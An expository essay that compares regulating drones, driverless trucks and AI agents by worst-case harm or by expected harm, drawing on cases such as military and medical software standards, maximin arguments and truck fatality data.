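# Regulating Autonomous Systems by Worst-Case Harm or by Expected Harm

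## Worst-case harm, expected harm and the rules built on them

Governments and companies set rules for machines that act without a person at the controls, such as drones, driverless trucks, and AI agents (programs that use AI models and other software to carry out tasks). Strict rules cost money and hold back useful products, so rule-makers need a way to decide which systems should face them. They can judge a system by the worst harm it could cause, or by how often systems of its kind cause harm and how much they cause each time. The two tests give the same result for many systems. They give different results for systems that almost never fail yet could fail terribly, and for systems that fail every week in small ways.

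### The basic terms

The *severity ceiling* of a system is the worst harm it could credibly cause in one event, however unlikely that event is. *Expected harm* is the probability of each harmful outcome times its size, summed over outcomes. Suppose a house has a 1-in-20 chance each year of a burst pipe that costs $2,000 and a 1-in-2,000 chance of a fire that costs $300,000. Its expected harm is $100 from pipes plus $150 from fire, or $250 a year. Its severity ceiling is $300,000. The insurer bases the premium on the expected harm, but the owner buys the policy because a fire could cost $300,000.

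People can't observe the probability of harm directly, so they estimate it from the *accident rate*, the number of harmful events observed per unit of *exposure*. Exposure is the amount of activity in which harm could occur, measured in miles for a truck, flight hours for a drone, and tool calls (single uses of another program) for an AI agent. A taxi firm with 12 crashes in 3 million miles has a rate of 4 per million miles. A new driver with no crashes in 500 miles has a rate of zero, but an insurer can learn almost nothing from so few miles.

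A probability of harm means little without the exposure it covers. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the chance of harm in one interaction with an AI system is usually low, but the chance of harm at some point in a year is much higher, because the small chances accumulate over users and time. If one interaction in a million goes wrong and people start a million interactions a day, something goes wrong about once a day. US nuclear officials faced the same problem in the 1960s, when a contractor estimated for the Atomic Energy Commission that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that this rate allowed for up to two major accidents a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors.

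Expected harm therefore depends on both the system and its use. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a statistical model for monitoring AI risk, defines that risk as the expected magnitude of harm. In its account, the same AI system can carry different levels of risk in different deployments.

### Two systems, two rankings

System A is a hypothetical fleet of delivery robots that scrape parked cars and knock down fences. System B is a hypothetical driverless fleet that hauls explosive cargo. It never has a small accident, but it could have an enormous one.

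| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 100 a year, $10,000 each | 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $500 million disaster |
| Expected harm | 100 × $10,000 = $1 million a year | 0.001 × $500 million = $500,000 a year |
| Severity ceiling | $10,000 | $500 million |

A regulator who goes by expected harm is stricter on A, which does twice as much damage on average, while one who goes by worst-case harm is stricter on B, whose worst event is 50,000 times larger than A's.

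The estimate of A's expected harm is more reliable than B's, though. A's is based on a hundred accidents a year, which people can log. B's is based on an assumed probability of a disaster that nobody has observed, since B causes no accidents in, on average, 999 years out of 1,000. If the true chance of disaster were 1 in 500 a year, B's expected harm would equal A's. At 1 in 100 it would be $5 million, five times A's.

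Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, call the formula "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a rare large loss with a frequent small one. They define risk as a list of scenarios, each with its probability and damage. Sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up their probabilities, starting from the worst, gives a curve that shows the chance of a loss at least as large as any given size. Expected harm is the area under this curve, and the largest possible damage is at its far end. Kaplan and Garrick treat the whole curve as the risk, but a regulator who has to put each system into one legal class must decide which feature of the curve counts.

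Legislators sometimes leave that decision open. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and "combination" can be read in several ways. Gasiola and colleagues treat expected harm as the most straightforward reading, but they note that it rates an extreme harm as minimal risk if the probability is low enough. They also describe rules that consider the two components in order. Under a severity-first rule, the regulator sorts systems by severity and considers probabilities only for the severe ones. Under a probability-first rule, the regulator first sets aside harms that seldom happen. A severity-first regulator would drop System A without ever adding up its hundred accidents, while a probability-first regulator would drop System B.

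Worst-case harm and expected harm both depend on what counts as harm. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares two industry standards. ISO 26262, which covers safety-related faults in road vehicles, counts only injury to people as harm, whereas UL 4600, written for autonomous vehicles, also counts damage to property, animals and the environment. Neither definition covers every problem that robotaxis have caused. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis getting in the way of emergency crews, but nobody showed definitively that any of them injured a person, so a measure that counts only injuries would record no harm from these cases.

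### Proxies and thresholds

Regulators rarely measure worst-case harm or expected harm directly. Measuring a severity ceiling would require causing the disaster. Measuring expected harm requires probabilities, which Gasiola and colleagues explain are hard to get because the work can involve combing through billions of records or tracing harm far downstream, at a cost that small firms struggle to absorb. Many of the events that matter most, such as someone using an AI system to create a bioweapon, have never happened or happen too rarely to yield a frequency. Roadside inspectors also need something they can check in a few minutes.

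Rule-makers therefore use a *proxy*, something easy to measure that a rule uses in place of the harm itself. A roller coaster operator, for example, checks a child's height to judge whether the restraint will hold the child. Drone rules use weight, with a well-known line at 250 grams. Truck rules use the cargo, and single out loads that must carry a placard, the diamond-shaped sign for hazardous materials. Companies that deploy AI agents use tool access, and sort the agent's possible actions into permission tiers such as run freely, ask a person first, or never run.

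These proxies mostly track severity. A drone's weight strongly affects how hard it hits if it falls, but has very little to do with how often drones fall. A rule based on weight, cargo or tool access therefore leans towards regulating by worst-case harm, whether or not its drafters debated the choice.

A *category threshold* is the value of a proxy at which a system passes into another legal class. The threshold is also a *cliff edge* if obligations jump there instead of rising gradually. Income tax brackets usually avoid cliff edges because the higher rate applies only to income above the line. A welfare benefit that stops outright at an earnings limit has a cliff edge, because one extra dollar of pay can cost a family the whole benefit.

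### Severity and autonomy

A more autonomous system is not necessarily more dangerous. A tanker of petrol holds the same energy whether a person or a computer drives it, and a robot lawnmower can run unsupervised all day, yet the worst it can do is injure someone who gets too close.

Autonomy most directly changes the probability of harm. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) defines the expected harm of an AI agent as the product of three factors: the probability of a harmful action, the severity of the harm, and the "blast radius", meaning the records, accounts, systems or dollars within the action's reach. The probability grows with every step the agent takes before a person reviews its work, because each step carries a small hazard. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action is 9.5% over 100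 unreviewed steps and 18.1% over 200. With a constant hazard like this, doubling the number of steps slightly less than doubles the probability. The paper describes the growth as faster than proportional, which would be true only if the hazard per step rose during the run. The blast radius is the same for both runs.

The separation is imperfect because supervision also limits damage after a mistake. The same paper's formula for severity is the magnitude of the harm times (1 − ψ), where ψ is the chance that someone detects the harm in time multiplied by the chance that they can then repair it. If an agent wrongly transfers $1 million, with an 80% chance that a reviewer notices in time and a 90% chance that the bank can then reverse the payment, ψ is 0.72 and the average loss is $280,000. Without the reviewer, the average loss is the full $1 million. The worst-case loss is $1 million with or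 without the reviewer, provided the regulator defines it as the loss when detection fails. There is some reason to define it that way where attackers are involved, because a capable attacker suppresses the logs and tries to act before the damage can be repaired, which makes repair least likely when the losses are largest.

Car safety engineering has a similar difficulty. Manufacturers use a hazard's severity, the exposure to it, and its controllability, which is roughly the driver's chance of avoiding the harm, to decide how much protection it needs. Koopman and Widen note that controllability becomes a problem when the vehicle has no driver.

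### Conceivable and credible worst cases

A worst case is *conceivable* if someone can describe a way for it to happen, and *credible* if there is enough reason to expect it that a rule-maker should plan for it. Ceiling rules need to use credible worst cases, because nearly every system has a conceivable worst case that is catastrophic. For example, a delivery robot could trip a surgeon on her way to an operation that would have saved a president and averted a war. A ceiling based on conceivable harm would therefore be useless for telling systems apart.

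American officials fought over this line in environmental law. Under regulations issued in 1978, a federal agency that went ahead with a project without knowing important facts about its effects had to provide a "worst case analysis", with some indication of how probable the worst case was. A contributor to the Environmental Law Reporter (1983) defended the duty by arguing that everyone would be wary of building a nuclear power plant in the middle of a city, however improbable a catastrophe might be, because a remote site avoids the risk. On this view, the analysis is meant to direct attention to consequences that are "improbable but unfortunately not inconceivable".

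In 1983 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that wrote the regulations, proposed that a harm should have to meet an initial probability threshold before the duty to do worst case analysis applied. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis* objected that this would let agencies skip harms of extremely low probability precisely when they did not know what the effects would be. The Council withdrew the proposal, but in 1986 it rescinded the duty itself, explaining in the Federal Register that worst case analysis could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation". Agencies still had to evaluate impacts with a low probability and catastrophic consequences, so long as credible scientific evidence, and not pure conjecture, supported the analysis. Weiss's *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements* describes the new test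 as a probability threshold.

Every definition of "credible" seems to include some estimate of likelihood. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warns the staff who assess changes to air traffic control that "possible is not necessarily the same as credible". In the FAA's *ATO SMS Manual* (2026), an effect is credible if it is reasonable to expect it under the given conditions within 30 years, the lifetime of a typical air traffic control system. The FAA also tells its staff to determine severity before likelihood and to treat the two as independent, but by then the 30-year test has already excluded the rarest outcomes. System B's disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, or about 3% over 30 years. If 3% is enough to make the disaster "reasonable to expect", B's ceiling is $500 million; otherwise, it is too low to be worth regulating.

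There is no obvious natural cutoff for a worst case. In *What is the 'Reasonable Worst Case'?*, Rougier (2020) observes that above some low threshold, larger hazard events are less frequent, and he describes the reasonable worst case as an example event that analysts select, mainly to compare different kinds of hazard. British planners exclude "highly unlikely extremes" when choosing theirs, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). In their pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill, though they acknowledge that the real share could be higher.

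Experts in one narrow field can disagree widely about how improbable an accident must be to count as "not credible". Hill (2019), in *Credible NCS Accident Sequences*, reports that a British working party on nuclear criticality safety (the prevention of accidental chain reactions) ranked eight terms by probability, including "unlikely", "incredible" and "inconceivable". Members placed "not credible" in seven of the eight positions. They also gave the phrase numerical values ranging from below 1 in 100,000 a year to 1 in 10 million a year, a hundredfold spread, and usage differed from site to site.

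Self-interest and lack of imagination can also distort the judgement. Around 1969, American reactor makers argued that a reactor's emergency shutdown system failing after a routine disturbance was not a credible event. Wellock reports that General Electric put the odds at less than 1 in 400 trillion, while the Atomic Energy Commission's staff put the unreliability of shutdown systems at about 1 in 1,000. O'Reilly's risk-assessment textbook, *Credible Consequences*, describes a meeting where analysts laughed at the idea of a large airliner crashing into a reactor, some time before hijackers flew airliners into buildings on September 11, 2001.

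A ceiling rule still requires a judgment about probability, but a much rougher one. The regulator has to decide only whether B's disaster is likely enough to take seriously. It does not need to know whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 500, although that difference determines whether B's expected harm reaches A's.

### Three positions

One approach classifies systems by the worst event each could credibly cause and applies equally strict rules however rarely that event occurs. A second classifies them by how often they have caused harm and how much, so a system with a good record is regulated more lightly. A third accepts accident records as evidence but requires more evidence as the worst credible event becomes more severe. Under the third approach, the owner of System A could keep operating based on a log of dented cars, while the owner of System B would have to show good grounds for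 believing the 1 in 1,000 figure before the trucks left the depot.

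## The case for regulating by worst-case harm

The owner of System B puts the chance of a $500 million disaster at 1 in 1,000 a year. Regulators who favour worst-case rules doubt anyone can know that figure until the trucks have run for a very long time, but they can see that the trucks carry explosives. They argue that if nobody knows how likely a disaster is, and nobody could undo it or pay for it, the rules should depend on how bad it would be.

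### Choosing without probabilities

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities of the possible outcomes, from what is now called *Knightian uncertainty*, where they can list the outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) asks on what basis anyone could choose between 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years. He also describes cases in between, where people know only that a probability lies within some range, such as between 1% and 5%.

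Calculating expected harm requires a probability for every outcome, so a regulator under Knightian uncertainty can't do it. She could use the principle of insufficient reason, which treats all outcomes as equally likely. If she lists two outcomes for System B, disaster and no disaster, the principle gives a 50% chance of disaster each year and an expected harm of at least $250 million. If she splits "no disaster" into "a minor spill" and "an uneventful year", the chance of disaster drops to one in three, although nothing about the trucks has changed. Sunstein calls the principle essentially arbitrary.

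*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and it needs no probabilities at all. The philosopher John Rawls, who used it to defend his principles of justice, thought it an unusual rule that makes sense only in special circumstances. Sunstein sets out the three conditions Rawls gave:

- The chooser can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
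- The chooser cares very little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The rejected options have outcomes "that one can hardly accept".

Rawls held that the case for maximin is strongest when all three conditions hold to the highest degree.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrated the idea with a choice between two gambles. Under option A, you either receive $100 or get shot. Under option B, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Maximin picks B because its worst outcome is better than A's. You might reasonably take A if you knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million, but risking it for an extra $50 looks foolhardy when you have no idea of the chance.

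Gardiner based a precautionary principle for regulators on this reasoning. Under it, regulators should take precautions against the worst case when Rawls's three conditions hold. He added that the threat must be "realistic", so his principle, like a ceiling rule, applies only to credible worst cases.

Suppose a regulator could make System B's trucks take roads that avoid towns, which would add an hour to each trip. The conditions hold because nobody has a reliable probability for the explosion, an explosion in a town would be unacceptable, and losing an hour matters little. They would not hold if the precaution were to ground a drone that carries blood to remote clinics, because the patients have a great deal to lose.

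A regulator can often check how much a precaution costs even when she can't check any probability. Sunstein illustrates this with two options, one with a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and the other with a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin picks the first because its worst outcome is less bad. That choice is sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but much less so if that difference is trivial and the difference between 10 and 15 is large. Sunstein thinks pure Knightian uncertainty is rare in regulation, but he accepts that this kind of rough comparison can justify maximin in some cases.

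Worst-case reasoning can apply even when probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes pessimism about unknown probabilities from a tendency to give bad outcomes extra weight. A homeowner who pays $400 a year for fire insurance against an expected loss of $250 gives a fire extra weight, even if she knows exactly how likely it is. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges Gardiner's claim that his version of the precautionary principle matches people's intuitions about the central cases, and instead proposes a handful of separate precautionary practices drawn from navigation.

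### Why software failures are hard to predict

Regulators who focus on worst-case harm can argue that failure probabilities are missing for autonomous systems partly because software controls them. Brake pads wear down, and an engineer who has logged thousands of them can predict how many will fail next year. A software defect is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever a particular input triggers it. A program that mishandles 29 February can run correctly for 1,460 days and then fail on every machine at once. Its clean record before that date doesn't help predict the failure, because the input that triggers it hadn't come up.

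The International Electrotechnical Commission's guidance report *Medical device software* (2009) applies this reasoning to devices such as drug pumps and patient monitors. It traces dangerous software behaviour to two kinds of mistake. Developers either specify the wrong response to some input, or specify the right response and code it incorrectly. Software doesn't fail at random through wear, and the probability of a defect is very hard to estimate, so the report advises analysts to concentrate on finding the defects that could lead to harm and to judge the resulting risks "most often" on the severity of the harm alone.

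The US military takes a similar view. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard known as MIL-STD-882E, rules out using historical data to estimate the failure probability of a single software function. The reason given is that software generally serves one specific application, so engineers can't estimate its reliability as they do for hardware.

The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device manufacturers, thinks this goes too far. It accepts that the probability of software defects is difficult to estimate, but points out that other probabilities, such as the chance of user error, are too. It thinks a manufacturer that follows good practice and runs nearly all of its code during testing can assume a failure probability of at most 1 in 100 per use, and at least ten times lower for software with a long record in service. It acknowledges that the most reliable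 figures come from real use, and that a new device generally hasn't been used yet when its manufacturer seeks approval.

Those limits are informative when a failure would be only a nuisance, but they are much too loose for rare disasters. If System B's fleet makes 10,000 trips a year, a disaster rate of 1 in 1,000 a year is 1 in 10 million per trip. Knowing that the software fails on fewer than 1 trip in 1,000 does little to confirm that rate unless the owner also knows how often a software failure leads to an explosion.

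### Replacing probability with control

MIL-STD-882E uses probability for most hazards. Analysts place a hazard in one of four severity categories and one of six probability levels, and a table converts the pair into a risk level. A hazard that could kill someone is a high risk if it happens often, but only a medium risk if its probability is below about one in a million.

For software, the standard uses a different table, which keeps the severity categories but replaces probability with the software's degree of control over the hardware. The numbers in the table run from 1, which requires the most safety work, to 5, which requires none.

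| Software's degree of control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: acts with no planned chance for anyone or anything to step in safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: acts, but leaves time for an independent safeguard to step in, or shows information an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: needs something else to complete its command, or informs critical decisions, with independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
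| 4. Influential: informs an operator's decisions, but needs no action from the operator to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

"Catastrophic" covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" losses start at $1 million and "marginal" losses at $100,000. Smaller losses are "negligible".

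If the Army bought a driverless ammunition truck, its braking software would count as autonomous because nobody on board could step in. Brake failure could kill someone, so the severity would be catastrophic. The table assigns this combination a 1, so the developers would have to analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing.

The Army also has a program that marks rough roads on a map for a dispatcher, who chooses the truck's route. Bad information could contribute to a fatal crash, so the severity is again catastrophic. But the program only informs the dispatcher, so it is classed as "influential" and its rating in the table is 3. The developers have to do in-depth safety testing but can skip the analysis of the design and the code.

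The table determines how much work the developers must do, and the Department of Defense says the table is not an assessment of risk. If the developers skip the work on the brakes, the program manager must either pay for it or prepare a formal case for accepting a high risk. Skipping the work on the map counts as a medium risk. The braking software therefore counts as a high risk until someone has examined it, however well it has performed so far.

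Many programs seem to do less than the table requires. Whitford, an engineer at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, reported in the presentation *Software Safety Functionality Hazard Assessment* (2015) that programs often work out the number for each function and then do little more than label and test the safety requirements. He judged that this provides, at best, the evidence required for a 3. For functions with a 1 or a 2, somebody then has to accept a high or serious risk without knowing its true size.

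The standard avoids estimating how often software fails, but its control categories still take account of whether someone is likely to catch a failure. Suppose the Army removes the dispatcher and connects the map program directly to the truck. The code is the same and the worst accident is still a fatal crash, but the number goes from 3 to 1 because nobody is left to notice a bad route, which makes a crash more likely.

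Pentagon officials DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in a presentation, *MIL-STD-882E*, that the department had updated the standard in September 2023 and that a technical group had since found 62 gaps in it. The department was considering whether to revise the standard or adopt standards from outside bodies. The 2023 update kept the five control categories, judging by a supplement from AEDC, an Air Force test organisation.

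### Harms that nobody can undo or pay for

MIL-STD-882E classifies significant environmental damage as catastrophic if it is irreversible and critical if it is reversible. Reversible damage leaves regulators time to learn. If delivery robots keep knocking down fences, a city can tighten its rules and the owners can rebuild, but tightening the rules after a fatal explosion is too late for the people it killed.

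A company that has to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to prevent that damage without a regulator's help. This works well for System A, whose owner pays about $1 million a year for dented cars and broken fences and will buy any fix that costs less than the accidents it prevents. But the incentive is too weak when the damage could exceed everything the company owns, because a court can't collect money the company doesn't have. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

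Suppose the owner of System B has $20 million in assets and could buy monitoring for $100,000 a year. The monitoring would cut the annual chance of a $500 million disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000.

| | For everyone | For the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $500 million | $20 million |
| Expected loss without monitoring | $500,000 a year | $20,000 a year |
| Expected loss with monitoring | $250,000 a year | $10,000 a year |
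| Saving from monitoring | $250,000 a year | $10,000 a year |

The monitoring would cost $100,000 and prevent $250,000 of expected harm, but it would save the owner only $10,000, so the owner won't buy it. An owner with the same trucks would need more than $200 million in assets for the monitoring to pay for itself.

Insurance doesn't solve this by itself. A policy that covered the whole disaster would cost about $500,000 a year even if the insurer made no profit, and an owner who expects to lose only $20,000 a year has little reason to buy it. Lawmakers can make insurance compulsory, but insurers need the probability of the disaster to set a price, and nobody knows it.

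The judgment-proof problem is a good reason to set rules before an accident instead of relying on lawsuits afterwards. It also supports using severity to decide who needs such rules, because a regulator can compare the worst loss with the owner's assets without knowing how likely that loss is. However, it isn't a reason to prefer worst-case rules to rules based on expected harm. A regulator who trusted the 1-in-1,000 figure could work out that the monitoring is worth $250,000 a year and order the owner to install it. The argument for worst-case rules therefore still depends on the probability being unknown.

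### Where the argument runs into trouble

Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic involves a rough judgment of probability, as every test of credibility seems to. Sunstein interprets this to mean that people sometimes know a chance is trivial even though they couldn't put a number on non-trivial chances.

Agencies have also had to limit which worst cases count. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) calls for more documentation from manufacturers if a software flaw could create a "probable risk of death or serious injury". Manufacturers have to judge this risk before taking any safeguards into account, as a worst-case rule would require. A footnote explains that "probable" excludes purely hypothetical risks.

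Screening out hypothetical risks still leaves many systems in the top class, because nearly every machine that moves among people could realistically kill someone. System A's robots cause $10,000 accidents, which MIL-STD-882E would call negligible. But a robot that swerves in front of a cyclist could cause a death, which the standard calls catastrophic, and that would put the robots in the same category as trucks full of explosives. A regulator could separate the robots from the trucks by adding higher categories, for ten deaths or a thousand, but these wouldn't distinguish a robot that might kill a cyclist once in a century from one that might do so every month.

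Maximin also does not easily justify rules aimed at autonomy itself. A load of explosives does the same damage whoever is driving, so a driverless truck and a truck with a driver are equally bad under maximin, which supports restricting the cargo or the route for both. Autonomy would change the worst case if it made new disasters possible. For example, one software fault could affect every truck in a fleet on the same day, whereas a hundred human drivers are unlikely to make the same mistake at once. A worst-case argument for strict rules on driverless trucks in particular needs a realistic scenario of that kind.

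### How a medical software standard changed

The medical device industry has tried regulating software by the severity of the harm it could cause since 2006, when the IEC published IEC 62304, its standard for developing and maintaining medical software. The standard sorts software into three classes. Roughly, class A software can't injure anyone, class B software can cause a non-serious injury, and class C software can cause death or serious injury. Developers of class C software have to document the most, including the detailed design.

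The 2006 text told manufacturers to assume a 100% probability that the software would malfunction in any way that could create a hazard. The Johner Institute, which quotes the passage, explains that if a program that displays prescriptions is assumed always to show the wrong drug, then patients will often take the wrong drug, and hardly any such program could count as safe. Georg Heidenreich, a member of the committee responsible for the text, said that the 100% figure applied only to choosing the class and not to judging whether the overall risk was acceptable. Some auditors still apply it to the overall risk.

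IEC's amendment, also titled *Medical device software* (2015), lists "a risk-based approach" to the classes among its changes. Manufacturers now classify software by the risk of harm in a worst-case scenario, after considering safeguards outside the software. Software belongs in class A if it can't contribute to a hazardous situation, or if the remaining risk is acceptable. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the software belongs in class B when the possible harm is a non-serious injury, and in class C when it is death or a serious injury. When choosing a class, manufacturers must still assume that the software will fail.

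For example, if a software error could make a drug pump's motor run fast enough to kill a patient, the software is in class C. The manufacturer could fit a weaker motor that can't deliver a dangerous dose at any speed, or it could require a nurse to check each dose. Either could justify a lower class, since the amendment accepts hardware, independent software and health care procedures as safeguards. But only the weaker motor lowers the severity ceiling, because it makes the overdose impossible. A nurse will sometimes miss an overdose, so the checks lower only the expected harm.

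This approach seems sensible because the manufacturer assumes the worst about the software, whose failure rate is hard to know, and estimates probabilities for motors and nurses, which it can test. It also gives manufacturers a reason to add safeguards, because the class depends partly on them.

The classes are still awkward to apply. The Johner Institute notes that software in classes B and C has, by definition, an unacceptable risk, although manufacturers generally can't sell products with unacceptable risks. It also advises manufacturers to develop all their software to the class C standard, partly because arguing about the class can take longer than the extra work. If many follow that advice, the classes will do little to separate dangerous software from harmless software.

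The 2006 text with the 2015 amendment was still the current version in July 2026, when the Johner Institute last reported on the revision. The IEC withdrew an earlier draft of a second edition around the start of 2022, and a new draft in 2025 drew nearly 1,500 comments. The institute expected another draft within weeks, a final draft no earlier than 2028, and publication perhaps in 2029. The planned edition would make the amount of work "commensurate" with the product's intended use and risk, and would have two classes instead of three. German committee members were already discussing whether manufacturers could keep something like the current classes B and C within the upper one.

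## The case for regulating by accident record and expected harm

Supporters of expected-harm rules start from the harm people actually suffer. A family that loses someone to a truck loses as much in an ordinary crash as in a once-in-a-century disaster, so a regulator who wants fewer such losses should add them all up and set the strictest rules where the total is largest.

Most of that total comes from ordinary accidents. Crashes involving large trucks killed 5,340 people in the United States in 2024, according to *Large Trucks* (2026), a fact sheet from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Those crashes involved 5,218 large trucks, so about one person died for each truck involved. A tanker that exploded in a tunnel might kill a hundred people, but ordinary truck crashes kill about that many in the United States every week. A regulator who ranked trucks by their worst possible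 crash would deal with the tanker first, while the ordinary crashes continued.

### What it costs to remove the worst case

Sunstein accepts maximin in some cases, but he objects to removing the worst case as a general policy because doing so can impose high costs, forfeit large benefits, and create new risks that nobody can put a probability on.

He illustrates the drawback with pandemics, where removing every worst case might mean ordering people to stay at home today, tomorrow and the day after. He also imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and as many lesser hazards of known probability, some as high as 90%. Under maximin, the society spends heavily on the catastrophes. After dealing with just one, it might have nothing left for the extremely bad hazards that will almost certainly happen.

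Gardiner's precautionary principle avoids this problem because it applies only where people care little about what they give up. Sunstein replies that this makes the principle close to trivial. People should obviously prevent a possible catastrophe if they give up almost nothing to do so, but the precautions people argue about usually require giving up a lot.

To show how much benefit maximin can forfeit, Sunstein compares allowing a new technology with banning it. Allowing it brings net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin requires a ban because a ban loses nothing. If those were the only two outcomes, a ban would do better on average only if the probability of the loss were above 99.5%. Sunstein thinks a regulator could reasonably allow the technology without knowing any probabilities, provided a $10 million loss is tolerable.

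The third objection applies when people respond to a ban by doing something else. If a regulator barred driverless trucks from carrying explosives, some of the cargo might move to trains that run through town centres. A train can carry far more than a truck, so the worst explosion could be larger, and its probability might be just as hard to estimate.

Despite these objections, Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when it would be unwise to wait and learn more. He accepts that this will lead to some excessive precautions.

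### Break-even analysis

Regulators often know the range in which a cost or benefit lies, even if they can't say which values in the range are likely. Sunstein suggests that they use break-even analysis, which here means checking whether the decision would be the same anywhere in the range. He gives four examples:

| Decision | Costs | Benefits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt a rule, for instance on cybersecurity | $100 million | $150 million to $5 billion | Adopt it |
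| Ban a technology, for instance fracking or some uses of AI | $500 million | $600 million to $500 billion | Don't ban it |
| Ban a technology with possible disasters | A wide range of exceptionally serious harms | $900 million | No answer |
| Ban a technology with unknown costs and benefits | Zero to $900 billion, or much more | Zero to $900 billion, or much more | No answer |

In the first two rows, even the smallest benefit exceeds the cost, so the regulator doesn't need probabilities. In the last two, whether the benefit exceeds the cost depends on where in the range the true value falls.

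The same reasoning works when the probability is unknown. Monitoring System B's trucks costs $100,000 a year and halves the chance of a $500 million disaster. It pays for itself if that chance is at least 1 in 2,500 a year, because halving a 1 in 2,500 chance of losing $500 million reduces expected harm by $100,000. The owner estimates the chance at 1 in 1,000. A regulator who suspects that the true figure is 1 in 500 or 1 in 2,000 can order the monitoring without determining which is right, because all three exceed 1 in 2,500. The uncertainty prevents a decision only if the plausible range runs from well above 1 in 2,500 to well below it.

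### The deaths that a ban would leave in place

A ban on driverless trucks could lead to more deaths if the trucks turned out to be safer than human drivers. Suppose a government banned driverless trucks with a weight rating above 10,000 pounds, which is NHTSA's threshold for a large truck. If those trucks would otherwise have driven a tenth of all large-truck miles, with 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, the ban would result in about 2% more deaths from large-truck crashes.

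| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in large-truck crashes in 2024 | 5,340 | NHTSA's count |
| Share of truck miles that would be driverless | 10% | Assumption |
| Deaths on those miles with human drivers | 534 a year | Assumes they are as dangerous as the average truck mile |
| Reduction in the fatal rate | 20% | Assumption |
| Deaths the ban leaves in place | about 107 a year | 20% of 534 |

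NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* put deaths in large-truck crashes about 7% lower in 2025. By that figure, about 99 deaths a year would still occur under the ban.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If driverless trucks had a fatal crash rate 20% higher than human drivers, the same ban would save 107 lives a year. Only a quarter of fatal large-truck crashes happen on interstates. If interstates carried half of all truck miles and driverless trucks stayed on them, those miles would already be about half as deadly as the average truck mile, and the ban would allow about 53 deaths a year that safer driverless trucks would have prevented.

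A 20% reduction is less demanding than it sounds, however, because 920 of the 5,340 people who died in 2024 were inside the large trucks. Driverless trucks with nobody on board would avoid nearly all of those deaths on the miles they drove, which would cut deaths by about 17% even if they crashed as often as human-driven trucks. To reach 20%, they would have to reduce deaths among everyone else by only about 3%.

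A ban also makes it harder to find out which assumptions are right. Sunstein points out that waiting for information can turn an unknown probability into a known one, although waiting also has drawbacks. Regulators can learn something from trials with a safety driver on board, but those trials don't show directly how the trucks perform without one.

### Rewarding a safer system

Suppose a firm has 200 driverless trucks that crash 4 times per million miles. A weight-based rule requires a safety driver in each one, at $80,000 per truck per year. If the firm halves its crash rate, it saves on repairs and legal claims but still has to pay for every safety driver, because the regulator would treat it less strictly only if it built lighter trucks.

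Suppose the rule instead lets a fleet drop its safety drivers once its rate falls below 3 crashes per million miles. Halving the crash rate would now save the firm $16 million a year, so it has a strong reason to pay for better sensors and brakes and to keep them working, because it would lose the saving if the rate rose back above 3. The whole saving depends on that one threshold, which a regulator could avoid by charging each fleet a fee that rises with its crash rate.

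Such a rule depends on crash counts that firms could try to lower by reporting fewer crashes or choosing easier roads. Past crashes can also be a poor guide to the current system. The safety engineer Koopman argues in the essay *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that every software update, equipment change or new operating area is a reason to doubt that an old record still applies.

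The incentive is much weaker for rare disasters. Suppose one owner of explosives trucks has a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster each year and a careless rival has a 1-in-100 chance. After ten years, the careful owner has a 99% chance of a clean record and the careless one has a 90% chance. The regulator will probably see two clean records and give the careful owner no reward for being ten times safer.

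### Britain's careful and competent driver

A legislature that wants to regulate by expected harm has to say what the harm should be compared with. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses human drivers. Section 2 requires the Secretary of State to write a statement of safety principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to secure two results:

- Authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".
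- Road safety in Great Britain will be better than it would be without them.

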